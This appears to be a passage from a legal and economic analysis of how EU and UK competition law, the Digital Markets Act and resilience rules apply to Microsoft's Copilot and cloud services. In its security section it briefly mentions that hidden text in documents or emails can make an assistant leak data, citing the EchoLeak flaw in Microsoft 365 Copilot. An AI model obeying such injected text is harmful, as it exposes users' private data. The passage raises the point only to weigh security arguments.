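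However, the word "assistant" covers very different functions. Many companies buy a separate program that searches their documents, drafts reports and carries out multi-step tasks, but hardly anyone would buy one to explain an error in an Excel formula. The Commission would probably have to define the tied product as a general work assistant and accept that the smaller functions belong to the suite. It would also have to base this definition on the period of the alleged abuse, since a function that companies buy separately in 2026 may be an ordinary feature of office programs by 2030.

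The CMA provisionally counted the Copilot features in Outlook, Word, Excel and OneNote as part of Microsoft's productivity suite. This is compatible with a finding of two products under Article 102, because British law lets the CMA group several products into one "digital activity" without having to prove that they are distinct.

### What customers can refuse

Microsoft's oldest arrangement for Copilot, selling it as a paid extra, is not tying under this test because customers can buy the suite without it and so face no coercion. Until December 2026, however, nobody could buy Copilot without a qualifying suite. To challenge that condition as a tie, the Commission would have had to show that Microsoft was dominant in assistants.

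Copilot Chat, the basic assistant, is a closer case under the tying test. According to the anonymous provider of AI services, Microsoft includes it with the vast majority of its enterprise suite licences. Customers pay nothing extra and can ignore it, but the same was true of Media Player, and Microsoft still lost that case. An administrator's power to switch the assistant off would probably not rule out coercion either.

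The dispute over Copilot Chat would therefore depend on foreclosure. Microsoft reduced what the free version offers during 2026, and an assistant with usage limits takes fewer customers from paid rivals than an unlimited one. But the provider complains that employees get used to Copilot Chat and come to think of Copilot as the normal AI tool for office work, which leads their employer to buy the full licence. Usage limits also fit that account, since a free version that runs out is a good way to sell the full product. Settling the dispute would require knowing how many paying Copilot customers started with Copilot Chat, and how many of them tried a competing assistant before they paid. Microsoft has the first figure but has not published it.

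If Microsoft put the full assistant into every business plan, that would be the clearest case of tying, and it would repeat what the company did with Teams in 2017. Google has done roughly the same with Gemini, but it has only about 10% of office software in the EU, so it faces little risk under Article 102.

Customers can still buy the suite alone instead of the more expensive tier, Microsoft 365 E7, or the discounted package for smaller firms. For these two offers, the question is how much it costs customers to choose another company's assistant.

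### A worked example with invented prices

In an invented example, a dominant vendor charges €30 per user per month for its suite, €20 for its assistant and €38 for the two together. A customer who already intends to buy the suite can add the vendor's assistant for €8. If a rival assistant costs more than €8, a customer who chooses it instead pays more than €38 in total.

Suppose that supplying the assistant costs €12 per user per month. An equally efficient rival that matches the vendor's offer loses €4 per user per month, or €24,000 a year on a customer with 500 employees. If the rival charges €12 instead, the customer pays €24,000 a year more than it would for the bundle.

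For each packaging option, the last column of the table gives the highest price a rival can charge without the customer paying extra to choose it.

| Packaging (invented prices) | Suite alone | Suite with assistant | Rival's highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices, no discount | €30 | €50 | €20 |
| Discount for buying both | €30 | €38 | €8 |
| Assistant in every suite | Not sold | €34 | €0 |
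| Assistant in the suite, cheaper version without it | €30 | €34 | €4 |

The last row resembles the Teams remedy. The customer has a choice again, but an efficient rival with costs of €12 still can't compete on price, because the two versions differ by only €4. Unbundling an assistant would achieve little unless the price difference came close to the cost of supplying one.

The result also depends on how much of the €12 is running cost. An extra user of a word processor costs the vendor very little, but an assistant uses computing power for every request. If the vendor would save €9 of the €12 by not supplying the assistant, the effective price of €8 is below that running cost, and the Commission may find the discount abusive after looking at its reach and duration. If running the assistant costs €5 and the remaining €7 pays for development, €8 lies between the running cost and the full €12,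 and the Commission also needs evidence of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. A fall in the cost of computing could move the same offer from the first case to the second without any change in price.

Differences in usage make this even harder, because an average of €12 may combine employees who ask two questions a week with a few who run long tasks all day. Microsoft bills its most autonomous functions by consumption, so the Commission would have to exclude both their cost and their price from the calculation for the basic licence.

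The same calculation applies to Microsoft's promotional package for smaller firms. In early December the package cost $23.50 and the suite alone cost $14, so the effective price of Copilot was $9.50, compared with $18 when bought separately. Microsoft does not publish its cost per Copilot user, so it is unknown whether $9.50 covers that cost. The offer applies only to the first year of a subscription, which counts against a finding of foreclosure, but would count for less if Microsoft kept renewing the offer. The Commission would in any case need prices and costs for customers in Europe.

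The E7 discount covers more products. A company that wants E7's security and identity tools but prefers another assistant has to buy the parts separately and loses the discount on all of them. A rival that sells only an assistant has to make up for the entire lost discount.

### Defaults and habit

A rival can lose because of placement as well as price. Microsoft places Copilot inside Teams meetings and throughout the Office programs. The anonymous provider of AI services concedes that outsiders can build add-ons for these programs, but complains that these cannot match Copilot's visibility, default status or ease of rollout for administrators. The CMA raised the same possibility in May, and added that AI functions which learn from use become more valuable the longer people use them. An early lead gained through placement could then become a lead in quality.

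The Commission's guidelines allow for weaker inertia among business customers, which helps Microsoft's case on the paid licence. This helps less with Copilot Chat, which comes with the suite, because customers do not have to buy it and may never compare it with rival assistants.

The provider's submission also quotes the Commission's Teams decision. The Commission wrote that most customers "tend to centralise on one product over time", and that they were likely to settle on Teams, which was already installed and seemed free, rather than pay for another subscription. The provider calls these statements conclusions, but they are only the Commission's preliminary assessment.

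Network effects are also weaker for assistants than for chat. Colleagues need to be in the same chat program to reach each other, so a company has a strong reason to choose one, but an employee can draft a letter with ChatGPT while the person at the next desk uses Copilot. Microsoft told the CMA that many customers do use several assistants for office work. If the figures support this, it would be Microsoft's best answer on foreclosure. Companies settle on one assistant mostly because of cost, since few employers will pay for two licences for everyone, and this makes the price of the second licence more important.

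Another defence is that Copilot has too little market power to raise concern. ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), from a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that Microsoft's power in AI assistants is clearly not substantial. That may well be right, but it would not end the case under Article 102, because the Commission can rely on Microsoft's dominance in office suites. The popularity of ChatGPT and Gemini would still be evidence that rivals can reach customers by other routes.

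### Access to mail, files and calendars

Outside programs have long been able to reach a customer's mail, files and calendars through Microsoft Graph, a general interface. The anonymous provider of AI services told the CMA that Graph does not give rivals the same access as Copilot. It listed gaps in the contents of Teams meetings, the handling of protected documents, whatever the user has open in an Office program, and data on who works with whom, but acknowledged that some of this may be partly available through other interfaces. The provider complained most strongly about Work IQ, the layer that supplies Copilot with context. It said that in June, connecting an outside agent to Work IQ through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to data, required a Copilot licence.

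If that is correct, customers lose much of their freedom to choose. In the invented example, a customer who wanted the rival's assistant would first have to buy the bundle for €38 and then pay the rival €12, or €50 in total. To match the vendor on price, the rival would have to charge nothing, even though the vendor sells its suite and assistant separately. By December Microsoft was offering outside agents a Work IQ interface, for which it charges by use. If customers do not need a Copilot licence to use it, the remaining questions are whether the fee is fair and whether the access is as good as Copilot's own.

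Microsoft gave the CMA a very different account, saying that its products use publicly documented interfaces, that its marketplace has thousands of outside add-ins, and that AI companies such as Google and Anthropic can connect to its programs "using the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". An API is an interface that lets one program call on another. Microsoft also supports the Model Context Protocol and a Google-designed standard that lets agents from different vendors work together.

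The two accounts conflict on a point of fact, which an authority could check by comparing the calls Copilot makes with those open to outsiders. The provider's proposed remedy would also serve as a check, because it would require Microsoft's own AI products to use only the public interfaces. If Microsoft's statement is true of everything Copilot does, the rule would require little change. If Copilot has private access to the data, Microsoft would have to open that access to others or give it up, and would then have its own reasons to maintain the public interfaces. The drawback is that Microsoft might hold back a new function until it had a stable public version, which would delay it for customers who never wanted a rival assistant.

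Under Article 102, the rules on refusing to interoperate would cover poor access. Because Microsoft has opened its platform to other companies, a rival would probably not have to prove that access is indispensable under *Android Auto*. Microsoft could still charge a fair fee. A company that sells only an assistant for documents and email has no claim to access under the Teams commitments, because it does not compete with Teams.

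### Security as a justification

Microsoft's strongest justification is security. An assistant can read many documents and emails, and if it handles permissions badly, it can reveal a salary list to someone who is not allowed to see it. Text hidden in a document or email can also make it send data elsewhere. A vendor therefore has good reason to check who gets this kind of access, and the CMA accepts that integration can improve security and performance.

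Yet allowing only the vendor's own assistant does not remove the danger. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's data by sending a single email, and which Microsoft has since fixed. Any language model with access to both private data and untrusted text carries this risk, so a rule that applied the same checks to Copilot and its rivals would address it more directly than one that favoured Copilot.

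A dominant vendor would therefore struggle to defend a refusal on security grounds if it could address the risk with certification, logging and the customer's existing permissions. It would have a better case for refusing a particular rival that failed those checks.

Security is an even weaker justification for a discount or an automatic inclusion. It may explain why Copilot should have carefully controlled access to a mailbox, but not why a customer should pay €38 for two products together and €50 for them separately. Microsoft would need evidence that selling them together saves money, for instance on sales and support. It would also find it hard to argue that a suite without the full assistant is impractical, since it sells one.

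### The British investigation

The UK's CMA is conducting the most extensive official inquiry into these questions. It is acting under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which has no force in the EU. A decision would bind Microsoft only for its UK business, and the Commission could not treat it as proof of dominance or abuse under Article 102, although it could investigate the same facts.

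The Act lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity linked to the UK. The company must meet a turnover threshold, have substantial and entrenched market power, and hold a position of strategic significance. That position can come from its size, the number of businesses that rely on it or its ability to extend its power into other activities. The CMA does not have to find that the company has broken any rule.

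The CMA opened its investigation on 14 May 2026. It covers five kinds of Microsoft product: office suites, PC operating systems, server operating systems, relational databases (which store business records in linked tables) and security software. The CMA estimates that 20 to 30 million people in British organisations used the office suites in Microsoft's 2025 financial year. It proposed to examine Copilot both inside the Office programs and in the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app, but left open how much of Microsoft's AI the final designation should cover. The investigation excludes household subscriptions.

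On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in all five activities. According to Woollacott, it attributed Microsoft's strength to barriers to switching, including commercial practices and integration advantages that encourage customers to take more Microsoft products. Before taking any action on Copilot, the CMA wants to investigate further whether customers can freely choose the AI tools they need and whether other AI providers compete with Copilot on equal terms. The proposal covers products that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

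Designation would not by itself change how Microsoft sells Copilot. It would allow the CMA, after a further consultation, to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for one company. The CMA could impose them to prevent harm that has not yet occurred, whereas the Commission has to prove an abuse under Article 102.

Three of the possible interventions that the CMA described in May are directly relevant to assistants. It could require Microsoft to let rival products work with its programs on fair terms. It could regulate default settings, set-up steps and prompts inside the programs that steer people towards Microsoft's own tools. It could also ensure that customers can choose alternatives "without any commercial penalty", including where Microsoft adds new functions to an existing suite. Read strictly, that phrase would cover the €12 discount in the invented example whether or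 not an efficient rival could match it, so the British rule could be tougher than the EU's price test. The CMA emphasised at the time that it had not decided whether any of these interventions was necessary.

The replies divide largely by commercial interest. In June the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns against Microsoft's licensing terms, asked the CMA to include Microsoft 365 Copilot in the designation, along with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. The anonymous provider of AI services wanted the scope to cover any Microsoft AI that draws on a customer's work data, wherever the user encounters it. It feared that Microsoft could otherwise avoid the rules by moving the assistant out of Word or the Copilot app. That worry is reasonable, since the assistant may soon do much of its work without a visible window. The provider also asked for binding rules,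 pointing to Microsoft's breach of the browser choice commitment. The CMA has kept open the option of accepting voluntary action from Microsoft instead.

The CMA published the replies to its October proposal on 2 December, and EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) summarises them. Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported designation. Microsoft opposed it, arguing that customers choose its products for their value and use others alongside them, that the scope was too broad, and that commercial success does not prove entrenched power.

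Much of this argument concerns the price of running Microsoft's software on other companies' clouds. The CMA lists AI features in office programs for further work alongside cloud licensing, communication tools and security software, and it may not examine AI features first. It has also commissioned interviews with British customers about how they buy business software and whether they could switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). Those interviews could provide evidence of how buyers weigh Copilot against other assistants, which the rivals' submissions lack. The CMA must decide on designation by 13 February 2027.

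### The WhatsApp case

The Commission has a case about a dominant platform and rival AI assistants, but it concerns Meta's messaging service WhatsApp. AI firms used WhatsApp's interface for businesses to let people chat with their assistants. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar providers whose main service on WhatsApp was a general AI assistant. The ban applied to existing providers from 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only general assistant on WhatsApp.

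Italy's competition authority had already begun an investigation in July 2025, for a reason closer to tying. It suspected Meta of abusing a dominant position by building Meta AI into a prominent place in WhatsApp without users having asked for it. The authority later extended the case to the new terms, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while the investigation continued.

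The Commission opened its own proceedings that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections and said it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply before a final decision. It may do this only in urgent cases, where it finds an infringement at first sight and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. It rarely does so, and its 2019 order against the chip maker Broadcom was the first under the current procedural regulation. In Meta's case it feared that smaller assistant makers would permanently lose their place in a fast-growing market before it could finish an investigation.

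Meta replied that people can reach assistants through app stores, websites and devices. It also said that it had not designed the business interface for chatbots and that they strained its systems. In early March 2026 it offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe for twelve months if they paid a fee per message. The Commission had not imposed interim measures at that point.

The case suggests that the Commission will regard a program people use every day as an important route to customers for an AI assistant, even when those customers can download a rival's app. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to Outlook and Word. The fee matters too, because a high enough price for access can exclude a rival as effectively as a ban, and Microsoft charges outside agents for Work IQ.

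In the WhatsApp case, however, Meta had shut rivals out completely, on a known date. Microsoft allows rival assistants, and the complaint is that they get worse access and less prominent placement, and that Microsoft's price is harder to beat. Proving any of these requires measurement, which makes a prima facie finding less likely and interim measures harder to justify. A complaint that Microsoft had suddenly withdrawn an interface that rivals depended on would be much closer to the WhatsApp case.

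### Two inquiries about misleading customers

Britain has joined Italy in investigating how Microsoft told households about more expensive plans with Copilot. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its inquiry on 27 July 2026 to examine whether Microsoft gave Personal and Family subscribers clear information before renewal about their options and the difference in cost (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). The CMA planned to give an update by the end of 2026. Neither authority has found an infringement.

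The Italian authority and the CMA each enforce both competition and consumer law, which makes it easy to confuse their roles. The CMA therefore has two separate files on Microsoft and Copilot, one on business software and one on household subscriptions.

The way a vendor sells an assistant can raise a problem under competition law but not consumer law, or the reverse. Suppose that Microsoft had written to every subscriber that their plan now included Copilot, cost more and was no longer sold without it. The letter might satisfy consumer law because it misled nobody, but it would describe a tie. Article 102 could apply if Microsoft were dominant in household office software and the tie could shut out rivals. Conversely, a vendor that keeps a cheaper plan without the assistant but hides it behind the cancellation page may have misled its customers, even if it is a small company whose sales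 harm no competitor.

The remedies also differ. An authority that finds misleading conduct can seek clearer notices, refunds or a fine, and does not need to regulate the terms on which a rival assistant reads a customer's mail. These cases may still provide evidence of how many people keep and pay for an assistant because their plan changed. The Commission could not simply apply those numbers to companies, because household subscribers are outside the market for professional online suites that it used in the Teams case.

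## Gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act

Microsoft has about 90% of the office software market in the EU, which is high enough for a presumption of dominance under competition law. Its share of the world market for cloud infrastructure is only about a fifth. Yet the European Commission has designated Microsoft as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for its cloud platform, Azure, while Microsoft 365 has no gatekeeper duties.

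### What makes a company a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a company that the European Commission has designated because many businesses depend on its core platform service to reach their users. The EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of core platform service, and office software is not among them. The ten are online intermediation (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.

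The Act divides a platform's users into business users, who use the platform to offer goods or services to others, and end users, who are everyone else. A hotel that takes bookings through a travel site is a business user, and its guest is an end user. A company can also be an end user, for example when it uses a search engine to find a supplier.

Unlike a finding of dominance, designation doesn't require the Commission to define a market or show that the company has market power, as the General Court confirmed in 2024 when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation. The Commission also doesn't have to show that any conduct has harmed competition. The duties are the same for every gatekeeper and start six months after designation, even if the company has done nothing wrong. A gatekeeper can't excuse a breach by proving that its customers benefit, a defence that Article 102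 allows. The Commission can apply both the Act and Article 102 to the same company, and Germany can still use its own Section 19a against gatekeepers.

The Act sets three requirements for designation and presumes that a company meets them when it passes certain thresholds.

| Requirement | Threshold for the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; the same service in at least three member states |
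| Important gateway between business users and end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can still argue that its service is not a gateway. *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a critical brief from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, notes that this argument succeeded for Google's Gmail and Microsoft's consumer email service, Outlook.com.

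Article 3(8) covers services that fall short of the numerical thresholds but still meet the three requirements. The Commission can't rely on a presumption here, so it has to investigate and prove each requirement, using evidence such as the company's size, network effects, lock-in and the way its services reinforce one another. Before the cloud cases, it had used this route once, in April 2024, for the operating system of Apple's iPad. That case was easier because the iPad had eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for end users.

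### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Amazon and Microsoft meet the financial thresholds, but their cloud services do not meet the user thresholds. Cloud providers mostly sell to companies, and Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that this makes individual users hard to count. A traveller who books a train on a website hosted on Azure uses Azure without an account and does not count as its end user.

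On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two were to assess whether to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the Act's numerical thresholds. The third was to assess whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. Officials from the Dutch competition authority joined the Commission's team.

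On 25 June 2026, the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally considered them gatekeepers for their cloud services. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists lock-in, high switching costs and investment that seemed to have "significantly outpaced" that of competitors among the reasons. The Commission also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". It suggested that customers who chose a provider for AI tended to use the same provider for their other cloud services.

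The European Commission confirmed this view in its final decisions of 8 December 2026. It described AWS and Azure as "important gateways for countless businesses" that offer digital services in fields such as travel, healthcare, finance and retail. It found that both had held a leading position for nearly two decades. Customers depended on them partly because "proprietary technical features in particular make it difficult for businesses to switch". Large investments in AI reinforced that dependence.

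Both companies must comply by June 2027. If they do not, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the third investigation is still open. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act*, experts were due to meet on 1 July 2026 to discuss interoperability, the financial terms on which customers buy cloud services, and other contract terms. The Commission has 18 months for its report, so it is due in May 2027, only weeks before the two companies have to comply. The Commission could then adapt the duties for cloud services through a delegated act, which it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. Amazon and Microsoft may therefore have to adjust to a second set of rules soon after the first.

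### Whether Microsoft 365 is a cloud service

Running on Microsoft's cloud does not bring Microsoft 365 under the Azure decision. The Act requires the Commission to list each service that is "individually" an important gateway. Through Azure, Microsoft rents computing power, storage and development tools to businesses. Microsoft 365 is a finished product that Microsoft sells separately and reports in a different business segment.

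The boundary is less clear for some components. Entra ID, which manages the accounts in Microsoft 365, was called Azure Active Directory until 2023, and companies also use it to control access to systems they run on Azure. It could be subject to the Act when it controls access to a customer's Azure database but not when it controls access to a mailbox.

The Commission could instead designate Microsoft 365 as a cloud service in its own right. The Act takes its definition of cloud computing from a 2016 directive on network security, which describes a service that gives access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". The directive's preamble counts applications among these resources. NIS2, which replaced that directive, expressly mentions software as a service, meaning programs that customers use online by subscription. Word on the web fits this description well, but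 the copy installed on a laptop, which the same subscription usually covers, fits less well.

Even so, the suite would have to be an important gateway between business users and end users. It would meet the threshold for end users if Microsoft's office suites are as widely used in the EU as in Britain. The CMA counts 20 to 30 million users in Britain, which would correspond to 130 to 195 million in the EU, about three to four times the threshold.

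It is harder to show that businesses use an office suite to reach customers. An accountant who writes a report in Word doesn't use Word to reach the client. For cloud services, the Act's annex defines business users as companies that offer their own cloud services from the provider's infrastructure, and an office suite has hardly any of these. The better argument is that, for companies that sell add-ins, the suite looks much like an app store. A maker of a meeting tool or an AI assistant reaches office workers partly through Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's marketplace, and Microsoft decides how visible the tool is and what data it can read.

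The Commission would need evidence that such vendors depend on Microsoft 365. Microsoft would certainly point out that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who never installed an Outlook add-in, but a vendor whose assistant has to work inside the customer's mailbox has fewer alternatives. The cloud cases will have taken almost nineteen months from opening to compliance, so a Microsoft 365 case opened in January 2027 would probably bring no duties before the middle of 2028.

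### Whether Copilot is a virtual assistant

The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions", including written ones, and in response "provides access to other services" or controls connected devices. Lawmakers wrote the definition in 2022 with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa in mind, but its wording is not limited to them.

A chatbot that only answers questions from its language model probably falls outside the definition, because it doesn't give access to other services. Copilot, however, searches a user's mail, schedules meetings, and uses plugins to reach files in Google Workspace. When an employee asks it to find a contract in a rival's storage service and send it to a client, it gives access to at least two services. Microsoft could argue that Copilot is a feature of the suite rather than a way into "other services", because most of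 what it reaches belongs to one subscription. That argument becomes weaker with every outside agent or plugin Microsoft adds.

User numbers are a bigger obstacle. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licences worldwide. Even if every licence were in the EU, that figure would have to triple to reach the Act's threshold for end users. Users of the free Copilot Chat would also count, but Microsoft publishes no EU total for them. For business users, the annex counts developers who make their programs available through the assistant. If either number is too low, the Commission would have to use Article 3(8) and prove that Microsoft has an entrenched position in a young market where ChatGPT and Gemini have far more users.

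The Act has no category for generative AI, and the Commission does not plan to add one. In its April 2026 review of the Act, the Commission concluded, according to ICLE, that the law needed no amendment, and it cited the cloud investigations as proof that the Act's "future-proofing tools" work. An AI service must therefore fit one of the ten existing categories or form part of a service that does. Adding an eleventh category would require a new law agreed by Parliament and the Council.

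The Commission designated Windows under the Digital Markets Act in 2023, so the Act already limits how Microsoft can use Windows to promote Copilot, but not how it uses Word or Outlook to do so.

### Six duties and what they would change

Article 5(8) bars a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one of its designated services as a condition of using another. Microsoft could not, for example, require an Azure customer to open a LinkedIn account. The rule does not cover the requirement that matters most for office software, that customers have a Microsoft 365 licence to use the full Copilot, because neither product is designated. If the Commission designated both, that requirement would be unlawful without any proof of dominance or foreclosure. A discount for buying the two together would remain lawful under this article, since it does not oblige anyone to buy both.

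Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to let users of a designated operating system easily uninstall programs and change defaults that steer them to the gatekeeper's own services, so Windows users in the European Economic Area can remove Microsoft's browser, Edge. In 2025 Microsoft announced that it would automatically install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows PCs that had its office programs, but it exempted the European Economic Area. The exemption is consistent with the Act, although the Teams case also gave Microsoft reason to be careful. If the Commission listed Copilot as a virtual assistant, Windows would also have to show a choice screen for assistants. On an employer's PC, however, an administrator may already have made the choice.

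Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users who want to switch between programs and services they reach through its platform. For example, a retailer might run its online shop on Azure, with a customer chatbot built on a Microsoft language-model service, and want to replace that service with a competitor's that is also available on Azure. From June 2027 Microsoft could not block the change or make it artificially difficult. Kirkwood suggests that the article could be used to unbundle the software services that cloud providers sell. That reading goes further than the text, which protects the customer's freedom to switch but does not require a separate price for each service.

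Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give competitors free access to the same features of an operating system or virtual assistant that their own products use. In March 2025 the Commission specified that Apple must let other makers' headphones and watches connect to iPhones as smoothly as its own. In January 2026 it opened a similar procedure on the Android features available to Google's assistant, Gemini. On Windows, if Copilot can read what is on the screen or respond to a dedicated key, the maker of a competing assistant can ask for the same access.

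The article does not give that assistant access to a customer's mail, because the mailbox is part of Microsoft 365, not Windows. This is the main gap in the Act for office assistants. If the Commission designated Copilot, a competitor could demand free access for its own assistant to the software features Copilot uses, whereas under the *Android Auto* judgment Microsoft may charge a fair fee. Microsoft could still take security measures if they were strictly necessary and proportionate.

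**Moving data under Article 6(9).** End users can have the data they provide or generate sent to another company, free of charge and in real time. A LinkedIn member could let a job site receive updates from their profile, and a cloud customer that counts as an end user could do the same with drawings it stores on Azure. The Data Act already gives every cloud customer a right to switch provider, but that right mainly helps customers who are leaving. The DMA lets a customer stay while sharing its data with a competitor, which is necessary for using an outside assistant. If Microsoft 365 were designated, an employer might use this right to send its emails and files to such an assistant, but the right would probably not cover the index and memory that Microsoft builds from them for Copilot.

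Article 6(10) lets businesses get free, continuous access to the data that they and their customers generate on a gatekeeper's platform. A start-up that sells an AI assistant hosted on Azure could request Azure's data on how its customers use the product. Under a related duty, providers may not use data from services hosted on their cloud to compete with those services, according to a Commission official cited in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft therefore could not study the start-up's traffic to improve Copilot.

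### Running Microsoft software on other clouds

The best-known complaint about Microsoft's cloud business is about how it licenses Windows Server, the system that runs many corporate servers. A company that already owns Windows Server licences can use them on Azure, but it usually has to pay for the software again if it rents ordinary shared servers from Amazon or Google. Many organisations use Windows Server to manage their employees' accounts, so licence prices affect where they put systems their office software depends on.

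CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, complained to the Commission about Microsoft's terms in 2022 and settled with Microsoft in July 2024. Google filed its own complaint two months later, claiming that running Windows Server on a competing cloud could cost up to five times as much as on Azure. Google runs a competing cloud, so the figure is best read as its estimate of the worst case. But even ICLE, which opposes the cloud designations, calls the concern about these terms the best-supported one in the sector and accepts that they make competing clouds materially more expensive. Google withdrew its complaint in November 2025, after the Commission opened the cloud investigations.

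The designation may not solve the problem. Article 6(6) protects customers who switch between services they reach through Azure, but the customers affected here want to take Microsoft's software elsewhere. Windows Server is also a different product from the Windows for PCs that the Commission designated in 2023. The third investigation is more promising, because the July meeting covered the financial terms of buying cloud services. The Commission could also use Article 102, but it would then have to prove dominance and abuse. In Britain, the CMA has taken up the issue in its investigation of Microsoft's business software.

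### The objections and Amazon's appeal

ICLE's main objection is that cloud services are not a "gateway" to customers. A shop on Amazon's marketplace reaches its customers there, but a shop that runs its website on Amazon's servers uses the cloud as an input, like electricity. ICLE argues that treating every large input as a gateway would make the Act a law about size. Amazon made much the same argument in June.

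The Act's wording weakens this objection. It lists cloud computing among the services it covers, and its preamble refers to services with the "capacity to affect" large numbers of users, which does not require direct contact with them. If only a meeting place could be a gateway, hardly any cloud infrastructure could qualify. ICLE accepts that cloud services are eligible, but asks the Commission to show that market structure lets a provider become a bottleneck. The Commission's published summary cites dependence and difficult switching, but does not explain how a cloud provider controls a business's access to its customers. The courts will probably look for that explanation in the full decision.

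A second objection is that the two companies' positions are not entrenched. ICLE cites these developments:

- Amazon's share of the world market fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026.
- Amazon, Google and Microsoft cut or abolished their fees for customers who move their data out in 2024.
- In a 2026 survey of 753 cloud decision-makers, 83% ran workloads on AWS and 79% on Azure, so at least 62% must have used both.
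- New providers that specialise in AI computing have taken about 5% of the market.

This evidence helps Amazon more than Microsoft, whose share rose to about 21% over the same period. Using two clouds also does not make it easy to leave either. The CMA and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that customers often place different workloads on different clouds and rarely move a workload between them. ICLE's figures on falling prices mostly predate 2017, and it concedes that some list prices have barely changed since. The CMA concluded in July 2025 that both companies had significant market power in British cloud services.

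The CMA's next step gives ICLE a better argument. In March 2026 its board accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies on data-transfer fees and interoperability instead of opening a gatekeeper-style investigation into their clouds. ICLE concludes that the EU should also have tried something milder, especially as the Data Act bans switching charges from January 2027. But the CMA cannot enforce those commitments, and it left open the possibility of a later investigation. ICLE is right that the timing of the EU decisions is a drawback, since the Commission designated the companies before finding out whether the duties fit.

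*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. Microsoft argues that Google is growing faster than either designated company and that leaving it out could distort competition. Google Cloud has about 14% of the world market, and the Act sets no market share at which a company becomes a gatekeeper. The Commission answers that AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU and have led for nearly two decades. ICLE thinks the courts might still find unequal treatment, because under Article 3(8) the Commission chooses whom to investigate. Even if they did, EU courts do not normally let a company escape a lawful decision because the authority did not act against another company. The more natural remedy would be to investigate Google as well.

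The Commission has not found either company dominant in cloud services, and a customer who sued Microsoft under Article 102 could not use the designation as proof of dominance. Supporters of the decisions sometimes claim more than the Commission found. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, welcomed the June announcement by accusing both companies of exploiting their "dominance in cloud computing" (Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*).

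Amazon says it will appeal to the EU courts. Its spokesperson called the designation wrong on the facts and the law, and its associate general counsel, Andrew DeVore, warned that it could discourage investment in infrastructure and raise costs for European organisations, according to Faisal. Microsoft had not announced an appeal when the decisions came out. Amazon's strongest precedent is probably the General Court's annulment of the designation of Facebook Marketplace, where the judges found part of the Commission's reasoning "vague and hypothetical". The Commission cannot rely on user numbers in Amazon's case, so the quality of its reasoning will matter even more.

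An appeal does not suspend the duties unless the court orders a suspension, which ByteDance failed to obtain in 2024. Amazon will therefore probably have to comply in June 2027, before the court rules on whether it is a gatekeeper for cloud services.

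## Dependence on one vendor: duties already in force for banks and energy companies

Resilience rules require banks to prepare for disruptions such as a week without mail, files and logins, and they are much more detailed for banks than for energy companies. Competition law and the Digital Markets Act limit what a vendor may do to its customers and rivals, but neither requires a bank to make these preparations.

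### Concentration risk for one firm and for a sector

Concentration risk arises when a firm or a whole sector relies on one provider that is hard to replace. The provider's failure could stop a single bank from serving its customers, or stop many banks at once, when none of them could take over another's business.

The number of suppliers is a poor measure of either risk. Suppose that nine banks need identity, email and files to operate, and that three vendors each sell all three services:

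- If all nine banks buy everything from vendor A, a failure at A stops all nine.
- If three banks buy everything from A, three from B and three from C, any one failure stops only three banks.
- If every bank takes identity from A, email from B and files from C, a failure at any of the three vendors stops all nine.

Under the last arrangement, each bank has the most suppliers, and the sector can fail in the most ways. Using several vendors reduces the risk only if one can take over another's work. The Dutch markets regulator (AFM) and central bank (DNB) interviewed financial firms about this in 2025. Their report, *Digital dependence of the financial sector*, concludes that running the same service with several suppliers in parallel is almost always too expensive and complex. Dividing critical processes among suppliers is more common but only partly reduces the dependence.

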